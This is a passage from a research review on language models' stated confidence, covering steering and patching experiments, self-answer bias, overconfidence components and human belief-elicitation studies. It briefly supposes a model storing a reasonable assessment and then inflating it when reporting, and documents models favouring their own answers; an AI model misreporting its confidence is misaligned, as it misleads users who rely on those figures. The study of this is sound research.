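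The first experiment steered the hidden states, as in the abstention experiment on the same model. The steering vector was the average difference between 25 answers that the model had called "almost certain" and 25 it had called "no chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the vector at the line break just after the answer raised the reported confidence, and subtracting it lowered the reported confidence. The effect was strongest at layers 21–25 at the line break, and at layers 30–35 at the final colon, where the model reports its confidence. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer. This pattern suggests that confidence information is present just after the answer and reaches the reporting position several layers later.

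The next experiment, called activation patching, damaged the model's information and then restored a piece of it. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, and the reported confidence dropped to the lowest label. They then put back the original hidden state at one position and one layer, and measured how much of the lost confidence returned:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{c_{\text{restored}}-c_{\text{damaged}}}{c_{\text{original}}-c_{\text{damaged}}}$$

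Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3 percent of the confidence lost to the damage, while restoring the token after it recovered none (−1.4 percent). If the damage had lowered confidence from 0.85 to 0.05, for example, recovering 24.3 percent of the loss would raise it to about 0.24.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break has this effect just because its hidden state carries the content of the answer. They swapped line-break states between questions of similar length. When a high-confidence question received the state from a low-confidence one, the reported confidence fell, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence did not produce these shifts. The text of the question and answer never changed, so the line break must carry something related to confidence that also works for other questions. Kumaran and colleagues argue that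 it is a richer assessment than the token probabilities provide.

Finally, they used a short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9 and blocked attention between chosen positions, so that information could not pass directly from one to the other. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10 percent of the reports, no more than blocking its attention to the token after the line break. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21 percent. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20 percent, and did so at earlier layers. This is good evidence that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the report.

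### How much is left to compute on request?

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their results rule out just-in-time computation at the request's final colon, and that stored confidence is the main mechanism but perhaps not the only one. The results support storage, but they are weaker evidence against computation on request, because the model could do some of the computation at other tokens in the request.

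Restoring one state at one layer recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence, which leaves about three quarters unexplained. This is a severe test, because the rest of the answer stayed damaged. The missing part could be stored at other positions, such as the last word of the answer, where steering also worked. It could also come from the model evaluating the answer again as it processes the request. The damaged answer would have prevented that too, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

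An experiment with the longer prompt supports the same conclusion. When Kumaran and colleagues hid the answer from all later tokens, 70 percent of the reports changed. When they let only the line break attend to the answer, 40 percent still changed. If the line break carried everything the report needed, that figure should have fallen close to the 10 percent seen in the control condition. Some information must therefore reach the report by other routes, and in this prompt everything after the line break is part of the request. Those tokens may be copying confidence that the model stored in the answer, or computing it.

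Gemma's answers came from an earlier run in which the confidence instructions stood at the start of the prompt, so the request for confidence could have influenced which answers it gave. The main prompt has no such request before the answer, but it opens by referring to an answer that the model "previously provided", which suggests that some kind of review will follow. The stored state therefore forms when the model reads its own answer in this setting, and it may differ from the state that formed when the model wrote that answer.

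Gemma stated its confidence in both runs, once with the instructions before the question and once with the request after the answer. The two sets of reports had a correlation of 0.63, which Kumaran and colleagues call moderate consistency. Gemma always output its most likely token, so random sampling cannot explain the differences. A correlation of 0.63 means that the reports share about 40 percent of their variation, which is not much for the same model rating the same answers.

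In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found a small group of components, mainly in the middle and late layers, that inflates the confidence a model reports. They tested a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with three billion parameters. Each model answered a question first, then gave its confidence from 0 to 99 in a second step. The components pushed this number up at the last token of the prompt. Shifting their output at that token cut Qwen's ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111, and its Brier score from 0.430 to 0.130.

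This is compatible with stored confidence. A model could store a reasonable assessment after answering and then inflate it before reporting it, which would be a misreport. But Zhao and colleagues looked for the components only in wrong answers where replacing the model's answer with the true one made the model less confident. Their finding may explain these mistakes better than it explains overconfidence in general.

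### Asking before or after solving

When a model is asked for its confidence after it has answered, the request can't change the answer, but the answer can affect the confidence it reports. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove this influence with a method called Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. One prompt gives the model ten questions and asks how many it can answer correctly, and a separate prompt asks for the answers. Neither prompt contains the output of the other, so the estimate and the answers can't affect each other.

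They tested three models on multiple-choice science questions at high school, college and expert level. The table gives the ECE, averaged over nine combinations of subject and level. (The averages printed in the paper appear to have the GPT-4o and Claude figures swapped, so these come from the nine separate results.)

| Model | Answers, with confidence in each | Answers ten, then estimates how many are right | Estimates only |
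|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |

Answer-Free Confidence Estimation both leaves out the answers and asks for a total instead of a separate confidence for each one. The middle column helps separate the effects of these two changes. With GPT-4o, about half of the improvement came from asking for a total. With the other two models, most or all of the improvement came from leaving out the answers.

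The method lowers confidence, which helps when confidence was too high. On 100 hard factual questions, GPT-4o averaged 87 percent confidence when it answered as it went, far above the 31 percent it got right. When it estimated without answering, its confidence was 25 percent, somewhat below the 36 percent it got right in a separate prompt. But on college biology, where Llama got 90 percent right, the method raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.014 to 0.171. A user also can't tell from one estimate for ten questions which answers to check.

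*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found that models' confidence estimates were usually better after they answered a problem than before. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were given one problem at a time. They first estimated their chance of solving it, with an instruction not to solve it yet. They then answered it and estimated the chance that their answer was right. The problems covered factual recall, logic and mathematics, for 21 combinations of model and subject. The later estimate had a lower ECE in 19 of them and a higher AUROC in 20.

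Most of these gains were small. In the five open models, the AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.08, and many of the individual differences could be due to chance. The largest gain was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, where the AUROC rose from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.79. In logic, the same model's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Working through a problem gives a model evidence it lacked after only reading the question, which helps it separate right answers from wrong ones. But having already given an answer also seems to raise a model's confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues isolated this effect by moving the same answer between the user's turn and the model's. Placing it in the model's turn raised even P(True), by 16 percentage points on average, and raised stated percentages by between 1.5 points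 in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B. Answer-Free Confidence Estimation avoids this increase, but it also loses the evidence that comes from working through the problem.

That explanation is still a guess, because neither study changed only the order. Kale's first prompt told the models to think about the number of steps and what could go wrong, while the later prompt did not. Xu and colleagues suggest that answering takes over the model's processing and leaves it with a default level of confidence, but they say the mechanism is unclear.

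Kale also trained linear probes on the open models at both stages. For factual recall, the probes' average AUROC was 0.70 before the answer and 0.76 after it. For logic it was 0.63 and 0.72, and for mathematics 0.63 and 0.67. The hidden states therefore contain a fair amount of information about success before the model answers. But Kale recorded those earlier states at the end of a prompt that asked for confidence, so the results don't show that the information would be there without the request.

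### What written reasoning adds

A model that reasons in writing has no single point where it settles on an answer and confidence begins. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt that produced the reasoning did not mention confidence, so this is a cleaner test than the one on Gemma.

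When Kumaran and colleagues damaged the question, the reasoning and the answer in Magistral, restoring the state at the line break after the answer again brought back much of the lost confidence. But replacing that state with an average had no more effect than doing so at the next token, whereas in Gemma it had disrupted the reports. The probes suggest that Magistral may not have needed the line break, because information about the coming report built up during the reasoning and was about as strong at the last reasoning token as at the line break. However, Magistral called about 92 percent of its answers "almost certain", which left few low-confidence cases to study.

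Reasoning that comes after the answer can affect only the reported confidence. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) prompted models to reason about their confidence before giving a score. In an initial analysis, this reasoning often justified wrong answers and made overconfidence worse. Newer models may do better, but the result fits with Kale's gains in mathematics, since a model gets new evidence by working through a problem and may only argue for its answer if it reasons afterward.

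### Does asking change what people do?

Economists who ask people for their beliefs also worry that the question may change the behavior they want to explain. They often test this with the public goods game. Each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot, and the experimenters increase the pot and divide it equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their money.

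In 2010, Simon Gächter and Elke Renner reported an experiment with a repeated public goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a shared pool. Some players predicted what the others would contribute and were paid for accuracy, some made predictions without pay, and some made none. Paying for accuracy made predictions more accurate and tended to raise contributions above those of both other groups. The game lasted several rounds, so players made predictions before later decisions, which makes the experiment more like a long conversation with a model than a single request for confidence after an answer.

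Other experiments gave different results. Rachel Croson found in 2000 that players who predicted the others' contributions gave less than players who made no predictions. In 2008, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker had people play 14 different games once each, and stating beliefs mostly had no significant effect on later choices. Elisabet Rutström and Nathaniel Wilcox studied a repeated two-player guessing game in 2009. Stating beliefs under a payment rule changed how people played, but only in the early rounds and only for players whose possible payoffs were very unequal. Simple unpaid predictions had no such effect. Whether asking changes play seems to depend on the game and on how elaborate the question is, and the direction of the effect also varies.

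Psychologists have found that giving confidence ratings can affect people's performance too. William Petrusic and Joseph Baranski showed in 2003 that people take longer over simple comparisons when they also have to rate their confidence. In 2017, Kit Double and Damian Birney found that giving ratings during Raven's matrices, a test of visual reasoning, tended to help people who were already confident in their reasoning and hurt those who were not. In studies like these, people soon learn that a rating will follow each answer, so they are effectively working under the request before they start the next problem.

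Researchers can give a language model the same questions with and without a confidence request, starting from exactly the same state each time, and count how many answers change. Experimenters who study people have to compare different groups, because nobody can see the same problem for the first time twice.

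## What does a stated confidence track?

In recent experiments, a language model's stated confidence only weakly predicted whether the answer was right, although people usually read 70 percent confidence as a 70 percent chance of being right. Stated confidence better predicted whether the model would keep its answer. It also rose when the answer appeared to be the model's own or had a familiar spelling.

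### Answering, rating, then committing or abstaining

In some experiments on confidence in rats, the animal chooses left or right according to a smell, then either waits for its reward or gives up and starts again. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, adapted this design for language models. The model first answers a question, then sees the question and its answer again in two separate prompts. In one, it rates how likely the answer is to be correct, either on a scale of ten labels or as a number from 0 to 100. In the other, it decides whether to give the answer to the user or abstain. The confidence prompt doesn't mention abstaining, and the abstention prompt doesn't include the confidence score.

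If stated confidence estimates correctness, it should help predict abstention, because models abstain more often when they are wrong. But it shouldn't predict abstention much better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran measures the difference as

$$\Delta=\text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

where the AUROC for abstention is the probability that a random answer the model committed to had a higher score than a random answer it withheld.

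Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. One set had factual questions with four options, and the other had harder science and mathematics questions with ten. The table gives the gap across the eight combinations of model and question set. The token probability is the probability the model assigned to the option it chose, after a temperature adjustment that Kumaran fitted on other questions.

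| Measure | Median gap | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten labels | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.26 |
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.018 | −0.06 to 0.14 |

The row for 0–100 scores leaves out Gemma 4 on the harder questions, where it gave a score of 100 more than 98 percent of the time.

The gap between the AUROCs for correctness and abstention was largest for Gemma 4's confidence labels on the factual questions. The labels had an AUROC of 0.53 for correctness, barely better than guessing, and 0.80 for abstention. Gemma 4's token probabilities had a much smaller gap, with 0.66 for correctness and 0.62 for abstention. On the same questions, the token probability gap was larger for Gemma 3 (0.14) and GPT-4o (0.10).

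The abstention prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o withheld 72 percent of its answers to the factual questions with the warning, and 35 percent when Kumaran removed it. The median gaps were almost the same without the warning (0.16 for the labels and 0.01 for token probability), so the warning can't explain them.

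The similarity of the prompts may explain part of the result, since two questions in the same format tend to get related replies whatever they are about. The model rates its confidence and decides whether to abstain in similar prompts that both present an earlier answer for review, whereas the token probability comes from the prompt in which the model answered.

### A threshold would produce the same gap

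A more basic objection is that even a model that reports its chances of being right perfectly can show a large gap between the AUROC for abstention and the AUROC for correctness. Suppose a model gives a third of its answers 90 percent confidence, a third 70 percent and a third 50 percent, and is right exactly that often at each level. It abstains whenever its confidence is below 60 percent. Its stated confidence predicts abstention perfectly, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.71, because some of the 90-percent answers are wrong and some of the 50-percent answers are right. The gap is 0.29, more than twice the median for the confidence labels.

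Kumaran recognizes this problem and tries to solve it by removing everything that stated confidence shares with token probability. For each combination of model and question set, he fits the line

$$c=\alpha+\beta p+\varepsilon$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence, $p$ is the calibrated token probability and $\varepsilon$ is what remains. Token probability was the best guide to correctness in these models, so it stands in for the evidence that the model has about its answer. If stated confidence is just this evidence plus noise, Kumaran argues, the remainder should predict neither correctness nor abstention.

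After Kumaran removed token probability from the label scores, the remainder predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but did no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). In four of the eight combinations, the AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so answers with a higher remainder were slightly more likely to be wrong. When he instead removed stated confidence from token probability, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). He concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, separate from any estimate of correctness.

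The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The noise would be unrelated to abstention if it entered only when the model reported its confidence. But if the model uses the same estimate of correctness to report its confidence and to decide whether to abstain, any error in that estimate is part of $\varepsilon$ and also affects abstention. Suppose, for example, that stated confidence is the sum of evidence and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with the same variance, and that the model abstains on the half of its answers with the lowest stated confidence. The remainder then has an AUROC of 0.83 for abstention and 0.50 for correctness. A model that uses a poor estimate of correctness for both purposes would therefore show the same pattern as a model with a separate readiness to commit.

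The results show that stated confidence and abstention share something that has little to do with whether the answer is right. How much they share depends on the model. For GPT-4o on the factual questions, removing token probability reduced the labels' ability to predict abstention by 83 percent, to an AUROC of 0.54. For Gemma 4 on the same questions, the reduction was only about 10 percent. Kumaran also accepts that an estimate of correctness can count as confidence without being accurate, and that stated confidence separates right from wrong answers a little better than chance.

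### More than token probability, but about what?

The experiments on stored confidence suggested that models draw on a richer assessment than their token probabilities provide. Token probability is still the better guide to correctness. These findings are consistent, because a score can contain a lot that token probability lacks without being more accurate.

In Kumaran's eight combinations, token probability explained only 2 to 16 percent of the variation in the confidence labels. Some of the rest is probably lost detail, since a ten-label scale that models use unevenly can't closely match a continuous score, and some comes from whatever else affects the model's report. When Kumaran combined the measures to predict correctness, token probability alone accounted for 42 to 87 percent of what they could explain together, and the stated scores typically added about 2 percent. For abstention,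 the better of the two stated scores typically added 34 percent and token probability 11 percent, and several measures shared much of the remainder. The two findings are therefore compatible, and most of the extra information in stated confidence seems to concern whether the model will abstain.

This comparison is less clear-cut for models that reason before they answer. Kumaran tested four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on four sets of questions. Stated confidence again predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median gap of 0.16. But in four of the seven combinations where he could obtain token probabilities, stated confidence also predicted correctness better than they did. A reasoning model has usually reached its answer before it writes the final option, so the probability of that option is close to 1 and carries little information.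 For multiple-choice questions, Kumaran therefore used probabilities from near or just after the end of the reasoning, which are a rough substitute.

Kumaran also looked at Gemma 4's hidden state just after its answer, before the abstention prompt. A linear probe trained on this state predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had seen its answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. He infers that most of the signal appears once the model has an answer. But at the end of the question the model had not seen the list of options either, and the abstention prompt told it to abstain if no option looked clearly correct, so the signal could partly reflect the options.

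Finally, he took the hidden-state direction that separates high from low stated confidence and removed the part it shares with the token-probability direction. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remainder made it abstain more often. Pushing it along the part of the token-probability direction not shared with stated confidence also changed how often it abstained, so both kinds of confidence seem to affect the decision to abstain.

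### When the answer looks like the model's own

A model's stated confidence in an answer might depend on whether the model treats the answer as its own. This would fit the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that confidence rose when they moved an answer from the user's turn to the model's. On the verbal scale, the rise averaged 27 percentage points over six open models and reached 46 for Qwen3 30B. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, confidence rose 22 points on the verbal scale and 11 points when the model gave a percentage. The bias also appeared outside multiple-choice tests. On arithmetic problems and two sets of free-answer questions, the six open models' stated percentages were 8 to 17 points higher on average for answers in their own turn.

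Each multiple-choice question had one correct option out of four, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100 percent. The average total was instead between 135 and 243 percent when the options appeared in the user's turn, depending on the measure, and between 198 and 315 percent when they appeared in the model's turn. If the scores mainly reflected a tendency to agree with the user, the totals would be higher when the options appeared in the user's turn.

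Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model trusts its own output, assuming it would have written something else if it had been unsure. This is partly reasonable, because in normal use the six models picked the right option between 58 and 83 percent of the time, so a model's choice is evidence that the answer is correct. But in this experiment, the researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn, so three quarters of the answers attributed to it were wrong. A model that sensibly put more confidence in its own answers would look very overconfident here. The test therefore probably exaggerates how overconfident the models are in answers they actually chose.

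The prompts for stated confidence also used different wording, asking about "your answer" when the answer was in the model's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's. The wording may account for some of the difference.

As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose copying the model's answer into a user message and asking for its confidence there. This requires no retraining, and anyone with access to a chat system can do it. Averaged over the six models, it lowered the ECE of stated percentages from 0.608 to 0.429 and that of the verbal scale from 0.501 to 0.240.

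### Defending an earlier choice

A similar bias appears when nobody asks for a confidence score. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 3 12B by having it choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then let it change its answer. This prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It could also include advice from a fictitious second model, along with an accuracy figure for that model.

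Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when its first choice was visible and 32.5 percent when it was hidden. Showing the first choice also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21. This confidence is a calibrated token probability, so the bias isn't limited to confidence ratings the model writes out. When the model received no advice, its average confidence stayed almost the same if the first answer was hidden. If the answer was visible, the model became overconfident by about 0.21, although its own earlier choice was the only new information. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also changed their answers less often when their first answers were visible.

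A model might simply copy the letter it sees. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answers 74.5 percent of the time, but its own correct answers only 8.8 percent of the time. So it checks the question again, at least when the question is this easy. Copying could still play a larger role when the model is unsure which answer is right.

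When advice disagreed with the same model's first answer, the model switched 39 percent of the time if that answer was visible and 85 percent of the time if it was hidden. With the answer hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, given its initial confidence and the stated accuracy of the advice. Advice that agreed with the model moved its confidence only slightly too far. A high confidence score after the model sees its own answer therefore doesn't mean the model will keep that answer when someone disagrees.

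### Familiar spellings and plausible mistakes

A model may prefer its own answer because the context shows who wrote it, or because the model would have given the same answer anyway. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) put different answers where the model's own guess would go and had the model write only the probability that the guess was correct, without telling it who had written the answer. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions.

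TriviaQA lists several accepted spellings for many of its answers. Confidence was 0.114 higher on average for the main reference answer than for the first alternative on the list, although both were correct. The difference was 0.152 when the two strings differed and close to zero when they were the same. The reference answer was also closer to how the models write. Correct model answers matched it 77 percent of the time and matched the first alternative 18 percent of the time. In the World Cup example, a model might give "Uruguay" more confidence than "Oriental Republic of Uruguay", although both name the same country.

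Whether an answer was correct affected the models' stated confidence less than how it was spelled. The correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The correct answer scored higher in about a third of the pairs, the two scored the same in 46 percent, and the wrong answer scored higher in 22 percent. The models did assign low confidence to absurd answers, averaging 0.183 when Kim and Kang supplied the answer to a different question.

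The two differences aren't directly comparable, because the spelling test used only TriviaQA. The small margin between right and plausible wrong answers is also partly to be expected, since models often don't know which answer is right and should then give both similar scores. The effect of spelling is harder to justify. A model might be unsure whether an unusual name refers to the right thing, or whether a grader would accept it, but it should often be able to tell that two names mean the same thing.

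When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. Kim and Kang think this may reflect agreement with what the model already believes, since the prompt didn't identify who had written the answer. When a model's own answer was correct but spelled differently from the reference, the two got almost the same confidence. This suggests that an answer gets more confidence when it matches what the model would generate, and that the reference spelling has no advantage of its own.

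### The components that raise confidence

Zhao and colleagues found the components that inflate stated confidence by taking questions that a model had answered wrongly, replacing its answer with the true one, and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. To compare the two prompts without depending on the exact number the model wrote, they measured how strongly it leaned towards high scores:

$$D=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{c\in H}x_c-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{c\in L}x_c$$

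Here $x_c$ is the logit of the first token of the score $c$, just before the model writes its confidence. The high scores $H$ are 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and the low scores $L$ are 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Because $D$ is a difference, raising all the logits equally does not change it. When the true answer replaced the wrong one, the change in $D$ correlated with the change in stated confidence at 0.82 in Qwen2.5 3B and 0.73 in Llama 3.2 3B.

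The true answer raised $D$ in some cases and lowered it in others. Zhao and colleagues searched for the inflating components in the cases where $D$ fell sharply. They estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference between the two prompts. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6 percent of the total, removed 74 to 79 percent of $D$ on two sets of factual questions.

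A further test on Qwen suggests that these components don't make the model overconfident specifically when it's wrong. Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with four kinds of answer. In one example, the model had said that Henry Feilden was an architect, but he was a politician.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the true answer | Political leader | −8.24 |
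| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer | Board game | −8.68 |

All four replacements lowered $D$ by a similar amount, and the plausible wrong answers gave the same ten most important components as the true answers. In these cases, the components seem to respond to whether the answer is the one the model chose, and hardly at all to whether it is true. This is similar to the preference that Kim and Kang found for a model's own mistakes, but stronger. The choice of cases probably exaggerates the effect, because their original scores were likely unusually high, and almost any other answer might have lowered them.

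The components are also only part of how the model assesses confidence. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on cases where the true answer raised $D$, none of the ten most important components were the same as before.

To reduce overconfidence, they changed the output $h$ of each of the top ten components at the last token of the prompt:

$$h\leftarrow h-\alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is the average difference between the component's output when the prompt contains the model's wrong answer and its output when the prompt contains the true answer. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Qwen's ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 with $\alpha=0.5$ on PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

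### Better ranking, or just lower scores?

Qwen's average confidence on PopQA was 66 percent, but only about 17 percent of its answers were right. Lowering every score would therefore reduce the ECE a lot, even if the new scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

We can check for this by comparing the Brier score with $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, the score of a constant forecast that gives every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy $\bar y$. The table compares the two for Qwen, using the best result at any steering strength. NQOpen contains questions that people typed into Google, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions.

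| Questions | Accuracy | Brier score before | Best after steering | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 17% | 0.430 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| NQOpen | 20% | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.162 |
| MMLU | 63% | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

On PopQA, steering improved the Brier score by 0.300, but giving every answer a confidence of 17 percent would have improved it by 0.289. The steered scores were about as good as a constant confidence on NQOpen and worse than one on MMLU. The comparison slightly favors steering because the table uses whichever steering strength gave the lowest Brier score, but it also favors the constant, which can't be set without knowing how often the model is right.

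The steered scores contain some information about individual answers. The reliability penalty in the Brier score is at least the square of the ECE, which is about 0.012 on PopQA. For the total to be 0.130, the resolution must be at least about 0.023, compared with zero for a constant forecast. But Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROCs, so it isn't clear whether or how steering changed the ranking. A constant forecast would achieve most of the improvement in the Brier score.

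The same check gives mixed results for moving the answer into the user's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options for each question, so giving every option a 25 percent chance yields a Brier score of 0.1875. After the move, stated percentages still did worse than this constant forecast in all six models, averaging 0.352. The verbal scale did better than the constant forecast in three models and worse in the other three. Its best scores were about 0.06, for the two Qwen3 models, so their verbal ratings separated right options from wrong ones well.

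## Do complicated questions and payoffs bias models as they bias people?

Complicated questions distort both the confidence that models report and the beliefs that people report, but the errors tend to go in different directions. People who are shown in detail how they will be paid for reporting a belief often move their answers toward 50 percent. Models usually report confidence near the top of whatever scale the prompt offers. The evidence on people is stronger because the correct probability is known in those experiments.

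### A question with a known answer

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) showed students a red urn and a blue urn, and a computer picked one at random. Students saw the chance of picking red, such as 8 in 10, and then reported how likely red was. Economists call the stated chance an induced probability. A student who understands the question only has to repeat that number, so any other report is almost certainly a misreport and not a different belief.

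The payment for these reports followed the binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013 to fix a problem with the older quadratic scoring rule. The quadratic rule pays less as the squared error of the report grows. People who dislike risk can make their earnings more even by reporting something closer to 50 percent, so the rule rewards truthful reports only from people who are indifferent to risk. The binarized rule pays a fixed prize, and the report affects only the chance of winning it. Reporting truthfully gives people the best chance of the prize, whatever they think of risk.

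In the urn experiment, the prize was $8. A student who reported a probability $q$ for red won with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the urn was red and $1-q^2$ if it was blue. If the true chance of red is $p$, the overall chance of winning is

$$W(q)=p\,[1-(1-q)^2]+(1-p)(1-q^2)=1-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2$$

This is highest when $q=p$, and a misreport lowers it by the square of the error. With a true chance of 0.8, the numbers are as follows:

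| Report for red | Chance of winning if red | Chance if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 costs one percentage point, or 8 cents on average. Such a small penalty might make people careless, but it doesn't explain why they would err toward the middle, since reporting 0.9 costs the same. The separate columns for red and blue show why they may do so. Moving from 0.8 to 0.7 gives up only 5 points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue, which looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that blue is only a quarter as likely as red.

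### More detail, more false reports

Danz and colleagues told all the students that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. They kept the task and the prize the same and varied how much else the students knew about the payoffs. The table gives the share of reports that differed from the induced probability. Each row covers about 60 students, with ten rounds per student.

| What students knew about the payoffs | All reports | True chance 50% | True chance 20, 30, 70 or 80% | Of these, false and toward 50% |
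|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A description of the rule without numbers | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Students with no details made about half as many false reports as students with full details. Half of the students with no details reported the induced probability correctly in all ten rounds, compared with 15 percent of those with full details. False reports with full details missed by an average of 17 percentage points, which is too much to be a slip of the slider.

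When the true chance was 50 percent, between a fifth and a quarter of the reports in every group were false. Payoff details made hardly any difference there, so some students would probably have misreported under any rule. Almost all of the difference between the groups came from reports on other probabilities.

Another 60 students started with no details but saw after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. There were only about 70 reports on uneven probabilities in those last two rounds, but 27.5 percent of them were false toward the nearest extreme and only 8.7 percent toward the middle. This doesn't really support Danz and colleagues' reading of the result as more evidence that payoff information pulls reports to the middle. The feedback made the students less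 accurate, but the pull to the middle shows up mainly among those who saw the full numbers from the start.

The problem extends beyond the binarized rule. In an online version with the quadratic rule, false reports on uneven probabilities rose from 25.6 percent without payoff details to 39.2 percent with them.

### Why do people drift to the middle?

Students may misunderstand the payoffs. To find the best report, they have to weight the two chances of winning by the probabilities of red and blue, which the calculator did for them. Danz and colleagues compare the groups to divide the false reports on uneven probabilities by cause. They attribute 38 percent to the task itself, because that share remained when students had no payoff details. Another 25 percent disappeared with the calculator, which suggests that students had trouble combining the two chances. The remaining 37 percent came from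 something else about the payoffs.

They acknowledge that the split is rough, and it depends on the calculator having cleared up every misunderstanding. But among students with the calculator, those who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers also made fewer false reports. So some of the 37 percent could be students who had the calculator and still didn't understand its results.

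Other students may have been hedging, accepting a slightly worse chance of the prize in the likely case for a much better one in the unlikely case. In a survey afterward, one student explained that reporting 50 percent gave a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Danz and colleagues also ran a test with no belief question. They told 162 participants that the chance of red was 20 or 30 percent and had them choose from the 11 pairs of winning chances available under the rule. At 20 percent, about half chose a pair that was too even and a fifth chose one that was too extreme, so at most 30 percent chose the best pair. The payoffs alone therefore draw people to the middle. The test doesn't show whether those people wanted to hedge or just failed to work out which pair was best. Dislike of risk doesn't seem to explain the students' false reports, since their attitudes to risk, measured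 separately, didn't predict those reports.

People can also drift to the middle of a scale for reasons that have little to do with payoffs. In 2020, Paolo Crosetto and colleagues had people bid in an auction against a computer, after telling them that every bid in the computer's range was equally likely. Most participants still reported beliefs that peaked somewhere inside the range. In 2023, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber attributed the drift to people's uncertainty about their own reasoning. Participants who were less sure that they had found the right answer, or who faced a more complex version of the problem, gave answers closer to an intermediate value.

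Neither effect can explain much of the urn result by itself. The students without payoff details used the same slider, and their answers showed no pull to the middle. Students also had little to be unsure about when they only had to copy a number from the screen. The payoffs could still create uncertainty, if students who are unsure how to interpret the winning chances settle for something in between. Uncertainty should also matter more for questions that require thought. After the students had seen balls drawn from the urn, they had to update the probability themselves. When the correct answer was well away from 50 percent but not extreme, 11.6 percent of reports with full payoff details were exactly 50 percent, compared with 2.9 percent without them.

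### A gender gap that came and went

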